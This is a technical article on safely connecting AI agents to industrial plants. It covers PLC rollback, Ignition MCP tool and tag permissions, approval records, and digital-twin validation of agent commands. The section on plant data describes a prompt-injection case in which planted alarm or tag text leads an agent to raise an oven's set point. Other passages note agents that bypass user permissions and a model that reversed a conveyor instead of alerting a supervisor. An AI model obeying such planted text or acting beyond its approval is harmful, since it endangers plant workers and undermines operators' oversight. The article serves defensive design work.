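The engineer still has to think of withholding the release, and the model has to be detailed enough for the question being tested. A crude model of a tank can reveal a missing bracket, but not how the pipes react when the valve closes quickly. The group built its system to find security flaws, not to test agents. A plant with Siemens controllers would also need a way to run Siemens' own controller software in the sandbox.

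### Approving and loading version 13

If the fault shows up in simulation, the agent adds the brackets and the tests pass, the program is ready for an engineer to review. Before approving it, the engineer should see the comparison with version 12, the test results and the latest comparison with the running controller. As with the cold plate, any later change needs a new approval, though a plant may exempt edits to comments, which don't affect the compiled code.

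Loading a program also affects the plant and carries its own risks. A download can include both hardware and software changes, and it may affect the data stored in the PLC, as Packt warns. If the controller lost its record that the tank was halfway through a cleaning sequence, a correct new program could start from the wrong step. Engineers therefore need to choose a time when the process can tolerate the change, and know what state the valve will be in during the download.

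These steps protect only this route to the valve. If an operator or an agent can also open the valve with a live command from the supervision system, that command needs its own checks.

### What restoring version 12 can't undo

Suppose nobody tested how the tank behaves without the laboratory's release, and the engineer loaded the faulty version 13. The level passes 80% at night, and the valve drains five litres a second into the sewer. An operator notices after ten minutes, when 3,000 litres of acidic liquid (5 × 600) have drained away.

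The engineer restores version 12, and the valve closes because nobody has requested draining. The version history matches the controller again, and a check of the software would find nothing wrong, but the liquid that drained out is lost.

In Yan's equation, S can return to its earlier value only if the snapshot contains everything that changed, but the prototype's snapshot contains only files. Yan acknowledges that restoring files can't take back an email or a request to another company's server.

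Yan suggests compensating transactions, which are actions that counteract earlier ones. If an agent rents a cloud server and a later step fails, the system would send a request to shut the server down. To do this in general, the sandbox would need a counteraction for every call it permits. The prototype doesn't include this.

A plant can sort an agent's actions by what it would take to undo them:

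| Type of action | Example | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent changes the valve line in the project, and nobody has loaded it | Restoring version 12 |
| Compensable | The valve drains the liquid into a catch basin | Pumping it back, which costs time and energy |
| Irreversible | The valve drains the liquid into the sewer | Nothing brings it back, and the plant can only limit the damage |

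The last two rows have the same valve command and differ only in the pipe behind the valve, so a sandbox can't determine the type from the tool's name or arguments. Someone who knows the plant has to supply it. The type can also change, because once the catch basin overflows, pumping can no longer recover all the liquid.

Restoring an old program can cause a new accident. Version 12 does not drain the tank automatically. If operators have increased the inflow because they expect version 13 to drain the tank, returning to version 12 could make it overflow. A rollback therefore needs the same check of the plant's current state as an update, although an operator may first have to close the valve by hand.

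This gives a practical rule for how much freedom to allow an agent. It can edit and test a copy of the project freely, because restoring an earlier version undoes mistakes there. Before a compensable action, the plant should confirm that the counteraction works and that there is enough time for it. An irreversible action needs its checks before it starts, and sometimes the plant can avoid it altogether. For example, with a large enough catch basin between the valve and the sewer, the plant could have dealt with the effects of the missing brackets by pumping for a few hours.

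## Ignition: giving an agent access to a plant supervision system

A live command from the supervision system skips the review and download that a new PLC program goes through. When an operator types a new set point, the controller usually starts using it within seconds.

Ignition, from the US company Inductive Automation, is a widely used platform for building plant supervision systems. The trade press article *Inductive's ICC event levels up* (Control, 2025) reports a record 1,529 visitors at the company's user conference. Ignition's central program, the gateway, exchanges data with the plant's controllers and stores it as tags, which are named values such as a sensor reading or a set point.

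### An official module in early access

Inductive Automation (2025) announced a proof-of-concept Model Context Protocol (MCP) module for Ignition in September 2025 and planned to release it in 2026. The module is meant to give AI systems access to tags, databases and configuration, and to let users write their own tools in Python. An early-access version followed on 13 February 2026, announced on the company's forum in *Anyone testing ChatGPT ability to rewrite JSON to create content?* (paul-griffith, 2026).

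The full release has since slipped to February 2027, according to later posts in the forum thread *MCP Module Early Access*. It should include a configuration web page and some ready-made tools. Until then, plants have only the preview, which will keep working with Ignition 8.3 but won't get new features. In the thread's opening post, Inductive Automation offers no support for the preview and reserves the right to make changes that break tools users have built with it.

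The preview also uses the June 2025 version of MCP. The July 2026 version puts tool names in the headers, but with the preview, a security gateway would have to read them from the message body.

Most early users want agents to help them develop projects rather than run a plant. In the company's download survey, about 80% wanted this kind of help, for example with writing scripts and building operator screens. Data analysis and live troubleshooting came next.

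The company also runs an "Ignition MCP server", which is easily confused with the module. That server only searches Inductive Automation's documentation, so connecting an agent to it doesn't give the agent access to a plant.

### How a configuration exposes tools

The preview comes with no tools, so an engineer writes each one as a script and adds a description for the model. An administrator then creates a server configuration, which lists the tools an agent can call and the security levels a caller needs. A security level is a named right that Ignition grants to a user or an access key.

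Take a factory that dries painted parts in an oven, where an agent may read alarms and write one temperature set point. The configuration would look roughly like this, with invented names:

```json
{
  "title": "Oven 2 agent",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "permissions": {
    "type": "AllOf",
    "securityLevels": [{ "name": "OvenAgent", "children": [] }]
  },
  "tools": {
    "project/Oven2": ["read_alarms", "set_temperature"]
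  },
  "resources": {},
  "prompts": {}
}
```

The agent's client sends an API key with each request, and the key must have the "OvenAgent" level. Inductive Automation's test example uses an asterisk instead of the two tool names, which exposes every tool in the project. That's convenient for a trial, but if a colleague later adds a tool that stops the conveyor, the agent will have access to it too.

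The security levels apply to the whole configuration, so any key that can read alarms here can also set the temperature. To separate these permissions, the administrator needs two configurations. Each configuration has its own web address, as Inductive Automation's staff explain in *Ignition MCP Server*, another forum thread.

The version number in the file is text that the administrator types, so it doesn't pin the scripts.

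Getting the preview to work has been difficult, and some of the attempted fixes weaken security. A staff member explained that API keys barely work with only the basic "Authenticated" level and need a custom level. Users in *MCP Module Early Access* were still getting refusals months later with the February build. While looking for the cause, they turned off the requirement for encrypted connections, gave keys extra rights on the gateway, and opened a test server to the public. An administrator who gets a connection should undo any of these changes that turned out to be unnecessary.

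### Tag permissions may not apply to the agent

Ignition can also restrict access to individual tags. Inductive Automation's *Tag Security Properties* describes three settings: who may read the tag, who may write to it, and whether it is read-only for everyone. Read and write permissions default to "Public", so anyone can read or write to a new set point tag until an engineer restricts it.

Tag permissions could let only operators and the oven agent write to the set point, and close every other tag to the agent, but whether this works depends on whose rights the tool's script has. A reply in *User role confusion* explains that Ignition scripts run with either the logged-in user's rights or system privileges. Scripts behind a Perspective screen, Ignition's web-based operator display, follow the user's tag permissions, according to *Security Concerns Regarding User Access to Tags in Perspective*.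 Other scripts on the gateway generally run as the system, without a user, and can write to nearly anything.

Some engineers rely on this. One contributor to *Memory tags, read only for all except gateway script* makes writing to a tag require a security level that no user has, so that only gateway scripts can write to it.

The module has no manual yet, and the early-access post doesn't specify which rights its tools have. Staff compare the tools to Ignition's web scripts, which run on the gateway, so the tools probably write with the system's rights. If so, the agent may still be able to change a tag that only administrators can change on the operator screen. A plant can test this by having a tool try to write to a harmless tag that its key shouldn't be able to change.

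The read-only setting is stronger. A read-only tag rejects every write, including those from scripts, according to a lesson on Inductive University, the company's training site, recorded with an older version of Ignition. The setting also blocks operators, so it suits sensor readings but not set points that people need to adjust.

Another option is to run the agent's tools on a second Ignition gateway. The plant's gateway can put the second one in a security zone, a group of connections with its own access policy. According to Inductive University, the policy covers access to tags, so the plant could let the second gateway read tags but not write to them. This restriction would hold even if the agent's scripts had full system rights on the second gateway.

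An agent could also reach the oven through Ignition's OPC UA server, which has different access rules, so blocking one route doesn't block the others. According to *Restrict OPC-UA Clients to Read Only*, Ignition checks the connecting user's rights for tags it exposes from its tag system, but tags listed directly under a device had no access control at the time of the post.

### What a write switch controls

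Engineers who don't want to wait for the official release can use community-written servers. Nodeblue's *ignition-mcp-server* has 17 tools, most of which read project files or live data. Two can affect the plant. "write_tag" changes a value, and "execute_script" runs Python code on the gateway. Both are off unless the operator starts the server with "--enable-writes".

This is a good default because someone who installs the server to ask questions about a project can't accidentally give the agent control of a conveyor, and text in a tag description can't cause the model to turn the option on.

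But once someone turns the switch on, it doesn't restrict the agent any further, whether to one tag, to sensible values or to times when the oven is ready. It also enables both tools together, so an engineer who wants the agent to change one temperature also gives it a tool that runs any script. Such a script could write to other tags or change the gateway itself.

The switch is also part of the community server, but the web scripts that carry out the writes are on the Ignition gateway, so another program with the right login could still call them when the switch is off. It's safer not to install the write scripts on a gateway used only for queries.

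*ignition-mcp*, a different community server with 37 tools, has a switch for running scripts but none for writing tags. One setting specifies the path for both reading and writing tags, so a plant that sets up reading could also enable writing. The server can also acknowledge alarms and delete projects, all with one credential.

Nodeblue recommends enabling writes only on non-production gateways, or when the owner fully understands what the agent can reach. It describes writes through its free server as "unaudited" and advertises audited, human-approved writes in its commercial product, Nexus.

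MCP's labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive protect even less than a switch does. FlowFuse (2026), another industrial platform that uses these labels, warns that they "do not enforce behavior".

### Four permissions for one set point

The oven normally runs at 150 °C. The paint gives off flammable vapour as it dries, and an exhaust fan removes it, so nobody should raise the temperature while the fan is off. A narrow tool for the agent could look like this:

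```python
SETPOINT = "[default]Oven2/TempSetpoint"
FAN = "[default]Oven2/ExhaustFanRunning"

def set_temperature(value):
    if not 140 <= value <= 165:
        return "Refused: outside 140 to 165 C"
    fan = system.tag.readBlocking([FAN])[0]
    if not (fan.quality.isGood() and fan.value):
        return "Refused: fan not confirmed running"
    result = system.tag.writeBlocking([SETPOINT], [value])[0]
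    return str(result)
```

The agent supplies only the temperature, and the script contains the tag's name, so the agent can't choose another tag even if the script has system rights. With Nodeblue's general "write_tag" tool, the model supplies both the tag and the value, so something else has to check them.

| The agent's request | Permission that stops it |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge an alarm | Tool: the configuration doesn't list one for this |
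| Set oven 3 to 150 °C | Tag: the script writes only to oven 2 |
| Set oven 2 to 250 °C | Range: the limit is 165 °C |
| Set oven 2 to 160 °C with the fan off | Circumstances: the fan must be running |
| Set oven 2 to 160 °C when this paint needs 145 °C | None of them |

A sandbox's network rules can't make most of these distinctions, because all the temperature requests go to the same address. Ignition's tag permissions can distinguish oven 2 from oven 3, but they only control who may write, so they can't check whether 250 is a sensible number. The plant needs rules in the script or the controller to check the range and the circumstances.

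The rule about circumstances is the hardest to get right, because someone has to think of every relevant condition. This script would accept a change while a technician is working inside the oven. It also blocks temperature decreases when the fan is off, even though cooling would help then. A better version would allow them. The fan can also stop just after the script checks it, so the oven's controller should cut the heat by itself if the fan stops.

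To stop the last request in the table, the script would need to know which paint is on the parts. It could look up the current recipe and calculate the range from it, as long as the recipe is correct.

### Who changed the temperature?

The factory now has two agents, one that saves energy and one that helps with quality, and a dozen people who talk to them. They all use the same API key. One night the set point rises from 150 to 162 °C and a batch of doors comes out discoloured.

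The gateway can verify that a request used the shared key, but it can't identify which agent sent it or who asked for the change. If the script writes as the system, the tag write has no user name. The chat histories may help if somebody kept them and the clocks match. But if two people asked for different temperatures in the same minute, the investigator may never find out whose request caused the damage.

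Even a named entry in Ignition's audit log can be misleading. In *[BUG] Tag writes that weren't permitted to write due to user permissions*, users report that version 8.1.48 logs a refused write as if it had succeeded. Others in the thread reply that the log is meant to record attempts, and that the tag's stored history confirms what happened. An agent's tool should therefore log the result of each write along with the request.

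A more immediate problem with the shared key is that people can use the agent to get around their own permissions. A trainee's account can't change the oven temperature, and the operator screen blocks the change when she tries. She then asks the agent to "warm oven 2 up a bit", and the agent does it with its own key. She may not know that she has bypassed a rule. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with high rights uses them on behalf of someone who doesn't have them.

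### Instructions hidden in plant data

Prompt injection can also come through the plant's own data. Nodeblue's server returns each tag's documentation along with its type and value, and the agent needs this text to work out what "TT-204" measures. Alarms can contain free text too, such as a message a supplier wrote when installing the equipment.

An attacker who can edit that text could add a false instruction to raise the oven to 165 °C whenever a certain alarm appears. The agent reads the alarm as part of its normal job, mistakes the text for guidance, and calls "set_temperature" with 165. The call goes through because the tool and tag are permitted, the value is within the permitted range, and the fan is running. The attacker has changed the live process without permission to write to the set point.

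Restricting the agent to reading alarms doesn't prevent this, and neither does making the alarm tags read-only, because the agent never has to change them. The people who run the plant have to consider who can edit the text the agent reads, since this may include contractors and suppliers who have never had access to the oven.

The script's limits still prevent much of the harm, because the allowed temperature range lets an attacker overheat some paint but not set the oven to 400 °C. With "execute_script" enabled, the same text could lead to almost any change the gateway can make.

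### Giving the agent its user's rights

With delegated identity, the user signs in and the agent acts with the user's rights. The trainee's request then fails for the same reason it would on the operator screen, and the log contains her name.

Products outside the factory already work like this. In Ping Identity's *PingOne Remote MCP Server (early access)*, which manages user accounts, each administrator signs in through OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving an application limited access without sharing a password. The administrator can then use only the tools their existing roles allow. PTC also uses OAuth for the MCP server in its industrial platform ThingWorx. For Ignition, Cirrus Link offers an add-on that checks the user's permissions before sending a tag write to remote equipment, so it is possible to pass a user's identity along with a command there too.

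The Ignition module's preview uses API keys instead. A plant can give each agent its own key and configuration, with a separate set for each group of users with different rights. The plant shouldn't rely on a tool's "requested_by" argument to identify the user, because the model fills it in and can get it wrong or copy a false name from an alarm.

The agent also shouldn't get all of its user's permissions. A shift supervisor may be allowed to change forty set points, but the oven agent needs to change only one. Each write should require both the supervisor and the agent to have permission. This limits what a prompt injection can do. Delegated identity alone doesn't stop prompt injection, since a misled agent can misuse a supervisor's rights as easily as a shared key.

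### Keeping alarm text away from the writing agent

The plant can also use separate agents for reading and writing, each with its own configuration and key. The reading agent reads the alarms and descriptions but has no tool that changes anything. The writing agent can set the temperature but never receives the original text.

This works only if very little passes between the reading agent and the writing agent. A written summary could contain the attacker's instruction. The reading agent could instead fill in a short form that ordinary software checks, with an alarm code from a fixed list and a proposed temperature. The form has no field for an instruction, though the attacker may still influence the temperature. Because the writing agent sees so little, it is less likely to notice a temperature that makes no sense, so someone else has to judge it.

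### Approving an exact value

A person can make that judgement, as long as the approval is specific. If an operator agrees to "adjust the oven temperature", a misled agent can still choose 165 °C. The approval should specify the tag, the present set point, the new one and an expiry time, for example oven 2 from 150 to 155 °C within the next five minutes. The script compares each request with that record, refuses anything that differs, and marks the approval as used after one write. If another operator has since changed the set point to 145 °C, the approval no longer matches the present value and the agent has to ask again.

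The approval record has to be stored somewhere the agent can't write. An agent that can run any script on the gateway could create its own approval, which is another reason to leave the script tool off. The operator should also see the original alarm and the recent temperatures, because a misled agent's explanation will probably repeat the attacker's reason.

To keep the number of approval requests manageable, the plant could let the agent change the set point by up to 2 °C on its own and require approval for larger changes. The script should measure each change from the last set point that a person approved. If it measures from the current value, the agent can go from 150 to 165 °C in eight small steps without approval.

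## Checking an action on a digital twin before the plant carries it out

An operator who approves 155 °C for an oven still has to predict what the oven will do. A simulation can make that prediction. The agent's command first goes to a software copy of the plant, and the real plant receives it only if the simulated result stays within the limits.

Two research groups have connected language models to such copies, which both groups call digital twins. The group at Imperial College London uses its copy to test the agent's proposals. The group at the University of Stuttgart uses its copy to connect the language model to the machines, so commands that pass through it move real equipment.

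### Propose, test, revise

In the Imperial design, an acting agent proposes a change, such as a new heater power. A simulation calculates what the change would do, and a validator compares the result with the plant's limits. If the validator rejects the proposal, a third agent turns the reasons into a new request, and the acting agent tries again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, control is supposed to pass to a cautious fallback program or a person.

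*Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2024) describes the group's first experiment, in which OpenAI's models switched a small heater on below 25 °C and off above 27 °C for 40 minutes. The task was so easy that the group built the check into the validator instead of running a separate simulation.

| Model | Correct at the first attempt | Correct after revision |
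|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 99.8% |

GPT-3.5 got 169 of its 423 decisions wrong at first, and revision corrected 107 of them. GPT-4o made only two mistakes, so the loop had almost nothing to fix. All four models are old, and a current one would probably need few revisions because the rule is simple enough for an ordinary thermostat to apply.

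### Two heaters and a fan

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, gave the agents a harder task. They placed two small heaters from a teaching kit far enough apart that they wouldn't warm each other. A fan blew on one heater throughout to imitate a fault. The agents had to hold the heaters' average temperature at a target by setting each heater's power between 0 and 0.3 watts.

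One agent proposed both powers. A temperature validator accepted the proposal only if it would bring the average closer to the target, and a power validator then checked that both powers were in range. Each validator had its own agents for requesting revisions.

Starting temperatures and room conditions varied between runs on the real heaters, which made fair comparisons difficult. So the group wrote a simulation of the heaters in Python and tested most of the models only on that. They call the simulation a digital twin, although it replaced the real heaters in these runs and sent nothing to them.

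The baseline was PID control, the standard method in industry. A PID controller calculates each correction from the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. The table gives the time-weighted average distance from the target, in degrees.

| Controller | Real heaters | Simulated heaters |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 0.82 |
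| GPT-4o mini | Not tested | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.2 | Not tested | 1.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | Not tested | 2.12 |

On the real heaters, GPT-3.5's error was about a third larger than PID's, which roughly fits Vyas and Mercangöz's description of the agents' performance as similar to PID's. On the simulated heaters, its error was nearly three times PID's, and the other models did worse. The researchers conclude that PID remains the best choice where speed matters, and suggest using language models to supervise or advise.

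They also ran the agents without the revision loop. In the abstract, they write that this revealed the loop's "critical role in handling nonlinear dynamics", but they give no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. The results with one heater are better evidence that revision helps, though for a much easier task.

An agent can also repeat a failed proposal when asked to revise it. In another part of the study, the agents had to find a permitted route from a faulty operating state to a normal one on randomly generated maps. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini found a valid route on every map within five revisions, but a small Llama model did so on only 30% of the largest maps. Some models kept proposing a route that had already failed, even though the new request included an instruction to avoid it. The revision loop therefore needs a limit on attempts and a safe fallback for when the agent reaches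 that limit.

### Why the heater agents made mistakes

The agents were prompted to calculate the temperatures 30 seconds ahead themselves, and they were bad at it. One model gave both heaters equal power even though one was already hotter. Another ignored the heat lost to the surrounding air. A third treated the 30 seconds as a single step, but the temperature changes continuously, so the calculation needs many small steps.

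These errors grew with time. In one comparison with a numerical solution, the language model's prediction was off by 0.09 degrees after 3 seconds and by 3.31 degrees after 30 seconds. Ordinary simulation software should therefore predict the outcome, and the language model should only propose the action.

The models were also slow, taking 34 seconds on average and 73 seconds at worst to make a decision with the real heaters. Meanwhile, the heaters stayed at their old power, so the temperatures had changed by the time the model answered. According to Vyas and Mercangöz, this mismatch led to more revisions and even longer delays. GPT-3.5 needed 59 revisions on the real heaters and 19 on the simulated ones. In the simulation, the group paused the heaters while the model was working, which nobody can do with a real plant.

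The experiment also departed from its safety design. When the agents ran out of attempts, the software applied the best proposal so far instead of switching to a fallback. It could therefore carry out an action that the validator had just rejected, which hardly matters for a 0.3-watt heater but could matter in a chemical reactor.

### A validator that can refuse

The group's later work is stricter. In the design by Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, the language model has no authority to carry out anything. The validator calculates a verdict z:

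z = V(x, a, K, M)

Here x is the state of the plant, a is the proposed action, K is the stored knowledge about the plant (such as its limits and interlocks), and M is the simulation or other model. The action reaches the plant only if z is "accept". If the attempts run out, a fallback that engineers designed in advance takes over.

The validator can check a proposal against rules or against a simulation. Rules can show whether the named valve exists and whether the plant may move from its current operating mode to the proposed one. These checks take very little computation, so the agent can try many times. But they can't detect that a temperature target is unreachable because the cooling valve is already fully open.

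A simulation can detect this. The validator copies the plant's current state into the twin, applies the action and calculates what follows. It accepts the action only if the simulated plant reaches a safe state in time and stays there, without needing more than its pumps and valves can deliver. Simulation takes longer, so the agent gets fewer attempts, and each rejection has to explain the problem in enough detail to help the agent correct it, such as "the tank would reach 97%, 7 points over the limit, because of the inlet pump".

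Vyas and colleagues consider cloud-based language models suitable for decisions that can take tens of seconds. They advise against the whole approach where a plant has to react within milliseconds or a few fixed rules already cover the possible faults.

In *From Detection to Action* (2026), Vyas, Gill and colleagues tested the design on a mixing unit and a chemical reactor. Two small OpenAI models found valid ways to recover from faults within the time available. But both plants were simulated, and a simulated plant probably matches its twin much better than a real one would.

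### A twin that passes commands on

In the Stuttgart dissertation *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) puts the digital twin between the language model and the automation system. The twin translates raw signals into text the model can interpret, so a sensor value that changes from 0 to 1 becomes a message that a workpiece has arrived. It also gives the model a list of functions. When the model selects one, a command handler converts the model's output into a call to the real equipment through OPC UA or a robot interface.

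This arrangement gives the model a clear description of the plant and a limited set of actions. But the control experiments executed valid commands, such as running a conveyor, without simulating them first. Xia leaves automatic checks that combine simulation with formal rules to future work.

In the first test, agents planned 50 production tasks for a modular laboratory system from requests in everyday language. Of the 50 plans, 44 (88%) ran without errors and achieved the goal.

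A later version reacted to events while the system was running. Xia's group compared its commands with the correct ones in 100 test cases. GPT-4o got 81% right overall. It got every routine case right but only 41% of the exceptions, such as missing parts and failed sensors, which the language model is supposed to handle better than fixed rules.

In one exception, a conveyor failed to move forward. The correct response was to alert a supervisor, but the model ran the conveyor in reverse to clear a possible jam. Its explanation was reasonable enough to get three points out of five from the human raters. The command might also have passed a check in simulation, unless the simulation included whatever was blocking the conveyor.

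The group then trained several models further on pairs of events and correct commands. GPT-4o's score rose to 100%, including on the exceptions, but the group tested the models on the same cases it had used to train them. The result shows that the models can learn a particular plant's procedures, but it provides little evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar fault.

In *An Architecture for Integrating Large Language Models with Digital Twins*, Xia, Jazdi and Weyrich limit the system to the role of an assistant. The user starts each task and remains responsible for checking the result. The dissertation adds that people need to be able to supervise and override the agents.

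This makes the user's job difficult, because a wrong command can come with a convincing reason. A simulation could help by showing the command's likely effects before the user approves it. The Imperial and Stuttgart designs would therefore work well together, with a copy of the plant for testing commands and a separate connection for carrying them out.

### Cutting the test copy off from the plant

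The twin has to be separate from the plant because a test on a connected twin could fill a real tank. The twin usually has the same signal names as the plant, so one wrong address in a settings file could cause this.

The test copy should receive readings from the plant but have no way to send anything back. It should run on its own part of the network, with no route to the controllers, and hold no passwords that work on them. A "simulation mode" switch in the software is weaker protection, since an update or a careless engineer can change it.

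A tested action could then become a live command in five steps:

1. Software copies the latest readings and controller settings into the isolated copy and notes the time of the readings.
2. The copy runs the agent's exact command, and the validator checks the predicted result.
3. The validator stores the approved command with the readings, the version of the model, the predicted result and an expiry time. The agent can't edit this record.
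4. A separate command service takes a new reading from the plant and repeats the check. Only this service has the password for the live system.
5. The service sends the command once, and monitoring software compares the plant's behaviour with the prediction.

The command service should take the values from the stored record instead of querying the model again, because the model might return a different number. If a person has to approve the action, the approval comes between the third and fourth steps. The last step matters most for slow actions. Vyas and colleagues recommend this monitoring for gradual changes, such as a slow temperature ramp, because the plant can depart from the prediction long after the command.

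### Keeping the copy up to date

Engineers regularly change a plant's control system to fix problems or improve performance, and each change makes its digital twin a little less accurate. In July, the automation company Emerson (2026) released the Ovation Curation Tool to address this problem in power and water plants. It compares the control system with its simulation and records what changed, who changed it and when. After someone validates the changes, a user can start an automatic update of the simulation.

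Emerson calls the tool the first of its kind, though the company had already announced automatic synchronisation between live systems and their twins for its Mimic simulation software (Emerson, 2023).

According to Emerson's product page *Ovation Curation Tool*, the tool usually first copies a change to a local store, where engineers resolve conflicts between old and new versions. The change then moves to a global store, from which other systems can receive it.

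A comparison like this could reveal the protection that a technician added to a valve program at night without telling the office. But the tool runs weekly, monthly or on request. If it runs every Monday and the technician makes the change that night, the copy is wrong for nearly a week. A plant whose agent tests actions every day should compare the two systems before each test, or at least confirm that nobody has changed the controller since the last comparison.

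The tool tracks the configuration, including the control logic, the named signals and the operators' screens. A good test also needs accurate physics and the current state of the process, for example that a tank is 70% full. If a pump has worn down and now moves 10% less liquid, the twin's prediction will be wrong even though the configuration is still correct. The twin therefore also needs a live data feed and regular recalibration.

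Emerson's tool can also send changes from the simulation to control systems, so engineers can install a new control strategy after testing it. Before they do, the tool analyses what the changes would disrupt and suggests solutions. This feature also gives agents another route to the plant, so an agent that can edit the simulation shouldn't also be able to start the deployment. Emerson (2026) described the new plant agents it introduced later in July as making recommendations while operators "always retain command".

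### A tank that keeps filling

A dangerous action can pass a check on even a perfect digital twin if the plant changes after the test. Suppose a tank is 70% full and must never exceed 90%. The agent proposes adding enough liquid to raise the level by 15 percentage points. The simulation starts at 70% and predicts 85%, so the action passes.

Meanwhile, another pipe is raising the tank level by 0.3 percentage points per second. The command arrives 40 seconds after the reading, when the level has risen 12 points to 82%. Adding 15 points brings it to 97%, well over the limit.

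The simulation calculated the effect of the action correctly, but it started from an outdated tank level. This problem arises from the time-of-check gap, the interval between checking that an action is safe and the action taking effect. A database can close this gap for a design release, but not for a tank, which keeps filling during the check.

A safer test allows for what could happen during the delay:

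measured level + planned change + maximum drift × delay + model error ≤ limit

Drift is the rate at which the level changes without the agent's action. If the prediction can be wrong by 2 points, the original plan gives 70 + 15 + 0.3 × 40 + 2 = 99, so the validator rejects it. Rearranging the test gives the largest addition it would permit:

90 − 70 − 0.3 × 40 − 2 = 6 points

The answer depends heavily on the delay.

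| Delay | Possible rise during the delay | Largest permissible addition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3 points | 15 points |
| 40 seconds | 12 points | 6 points |
| 60 seconds | 18 points | 0 points |
| 73 seconds | 22 points | None, because the tank could pass 90% without any addition |

The agent could safely add the full 15 points with a delay of 10 seconds, but it couldn't add any with a delay of 73 seconds, the longest decision time in the experiment with the real heaters.

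The delay runs from the sensor reading until the action has had its full effect. If pumping in the 6 points takes 20 seconds, the total delay is 60 seconds instead of 40, which leaves no room for them. The delay includes the language model's thinking time if the software takes the reading before the model starts working. If the software takes a new reading after the model has made its proposal, the delay includes only the simulation, the approval and the action itself.

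The drift has to be the fastest rise that could plausibly occur, which may exceed the present rate. If a second inlet could open and double the inflow, the level could rise by 24 points in 40 seconds, and no addition would pass the test.

The allowance for model error should come from comparing past predictions with what the plant did over a similar length of time, because an error can be tiny after 3 seconds and serious after 30, as it was in the heater agents' predictions. The allowance should also cover the level sensor's inaccuracy.

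This formula suits one tank with one upper limit. Draining would need a similar test for the lower limit. In a reactor, where temperature and pressure affect each other, adding up the separate margins may not be enough. The validator could instead run the simulation several times with the worst plausible starting values and disturbances, although this adds to the delay.

The safer test will also block some harmless actions. For example, if the inflow stops just after the reading, adding 15 points would bring the tank to only 85%. Blocking a harmless action is usually acceptable if the action can wait.

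### What a passing simulation can miss

The formula assumes that the measured level is roughly accurate. If the sensor is stuck at 70% while the tank is really at 84%, the simulation starts from the wrong level, and so does every later check that uses the same sensor. An attacker who can falsify the reading can deceive the plant's operators and make the twin's simulation wrong at the same time.

A second sensor of a different type helps, because one fault is less likely to affect both. The twin can also reveal some false readings. If the measured inflow should raise the level by 0.3 percentage points per second, the level should rise from 70% to 82% in 40 seconds. If the sensor still reads 70%, either the sensor or the flow measurement is probably wrong, and the validator should stop approving additions until someone finds out which. This check won't catch an attacker who falsifies all the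 readings consistently.

Real conditions can also fall outside the range for which engineers built the model. For example, they may have calibrated it with water, but the tank now contains a liquid that foams. The simulation will still produce a precise number, with no sign that it is unreliable. Based on an experiment in which agents adjusted a simulated mixing process, Xia similarly warns that agents can choose settings that look plausible but are physically invalid if the simulated state is incomplete or too simple.

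Engineers should therefore record the range of levels, temperatures and materials for which they have compared the model with the plant. The validator can then treat anything outside that range as unknown and hold the action, even if the prediction looks good.

Some harm appears only after the simulated period ends. The added liquid might react slowly with what is already in the tank and overheat it two hours later. A simulation of the next five minutes would not show this, so the action would pass the check. This is one reason Vyas and colleagues require the plant to stay in a safe state as well as reach it.

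A longer simulation can help, but only if the model includes the slow reaction. If engineers know which actions the agent is likely to need, they can run the long simulations beforehand, so the final check needs only a short one. The plant can also add the liquid in small portions and wait for the temperature to settle between them.

Actions that are safe individually can also cause harm together. A single quick change in pump speed does little damage, but hundreds in a day could wear out the bearings. A validator that checks each action without considering earlier ones won't detect this, so the plant also needs a limit on the total over a day or a week.

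### Making approvals expire

An approval should expire once the plant could have changed too much since the reading it was based on. For the tank, the approval to add 15 points should expire early enough for the liquid to be in the tank within 10 seconds of the reading. An approval for 6 points can allow 40 seconds. The time has to be counted from the reading, not from the validator's decision, because the reading could already be a minute old when the validator decides.

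Ten seconds is too short for most people to make a careful decision, but taking a fresh reading just before the command runs solves much of this problem. The operator can take a minute to approve the plan in principle, and the command service then checks whether it is still safe. Suppose the service needs one more second to complete the action. If the level is now 82%, the test gives 82 + 15 + 0.3 + 2 = 99.3, and the service rejects the action. If the inflow stopped earlier and the level is still 70%, the result is 87.3, and the action can go ahead. A fixed allowance for a long delay would have blocked this harmless action.

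Even with a fresh reading, an addition that takes 20 seconds to pump needs an allowance for that time. The service can also keep reading the level during pumping and stop early if the level rises faster than predicted.

The validator should also refuse to approve anything when the twin is out of date. It can test for this in several ways:

- The controller's configuration differs from the copy's.
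- The latest readings are more than a few seconds old.
- The twin's recent predictions have missed the measured values by more than the permitted error.

For example, if the twin predicted a level of 82% and a reliable sensor shows 77%, the error is 5 points, more than twice the 2 points the test allows. The cause might be a blocked pipe, a worn pump or a change that nobody recorded. Until someone finds the cause, the twin's approval of the next action is only weak evidence that the action is safe.

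Refusing the agent's command doesn't make the tank safe, because at 0.3 percentage points per second the level still reaches 90% in 67 seconds. The ordinary controls must be able to stop the inflow without waiting for the agent, the twin or the validator. Engineers should choose this response in advance and test it under different conditions, since closing an inlet suddenly can raise the pressure in its feed pipe.

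## Machine functions as tools: limits enforced by the device

The checks on a digital twin run in software between the agent and the plant. If that software fails or an attacker takes it over, only the limits inside the machine are left. How well they protect depends partly on what the machine lets a caller request.

In skill-based manufacturing, a machine offers a small set of named functions called skills, such as "drill" or "transport", and its own program controls the individual movements. OPC UA can expose each skill as a method, a function that other software calls with typed arguments. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can offer that method to an agent as a tool. An agent with only a "drill" tool can choose the hole's diameter, but it can't open the clamp while the drill is turning, because no skill does that. An agent that can write any value in the controller doesn't have this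 restriction.

### A simulated factory run by agents

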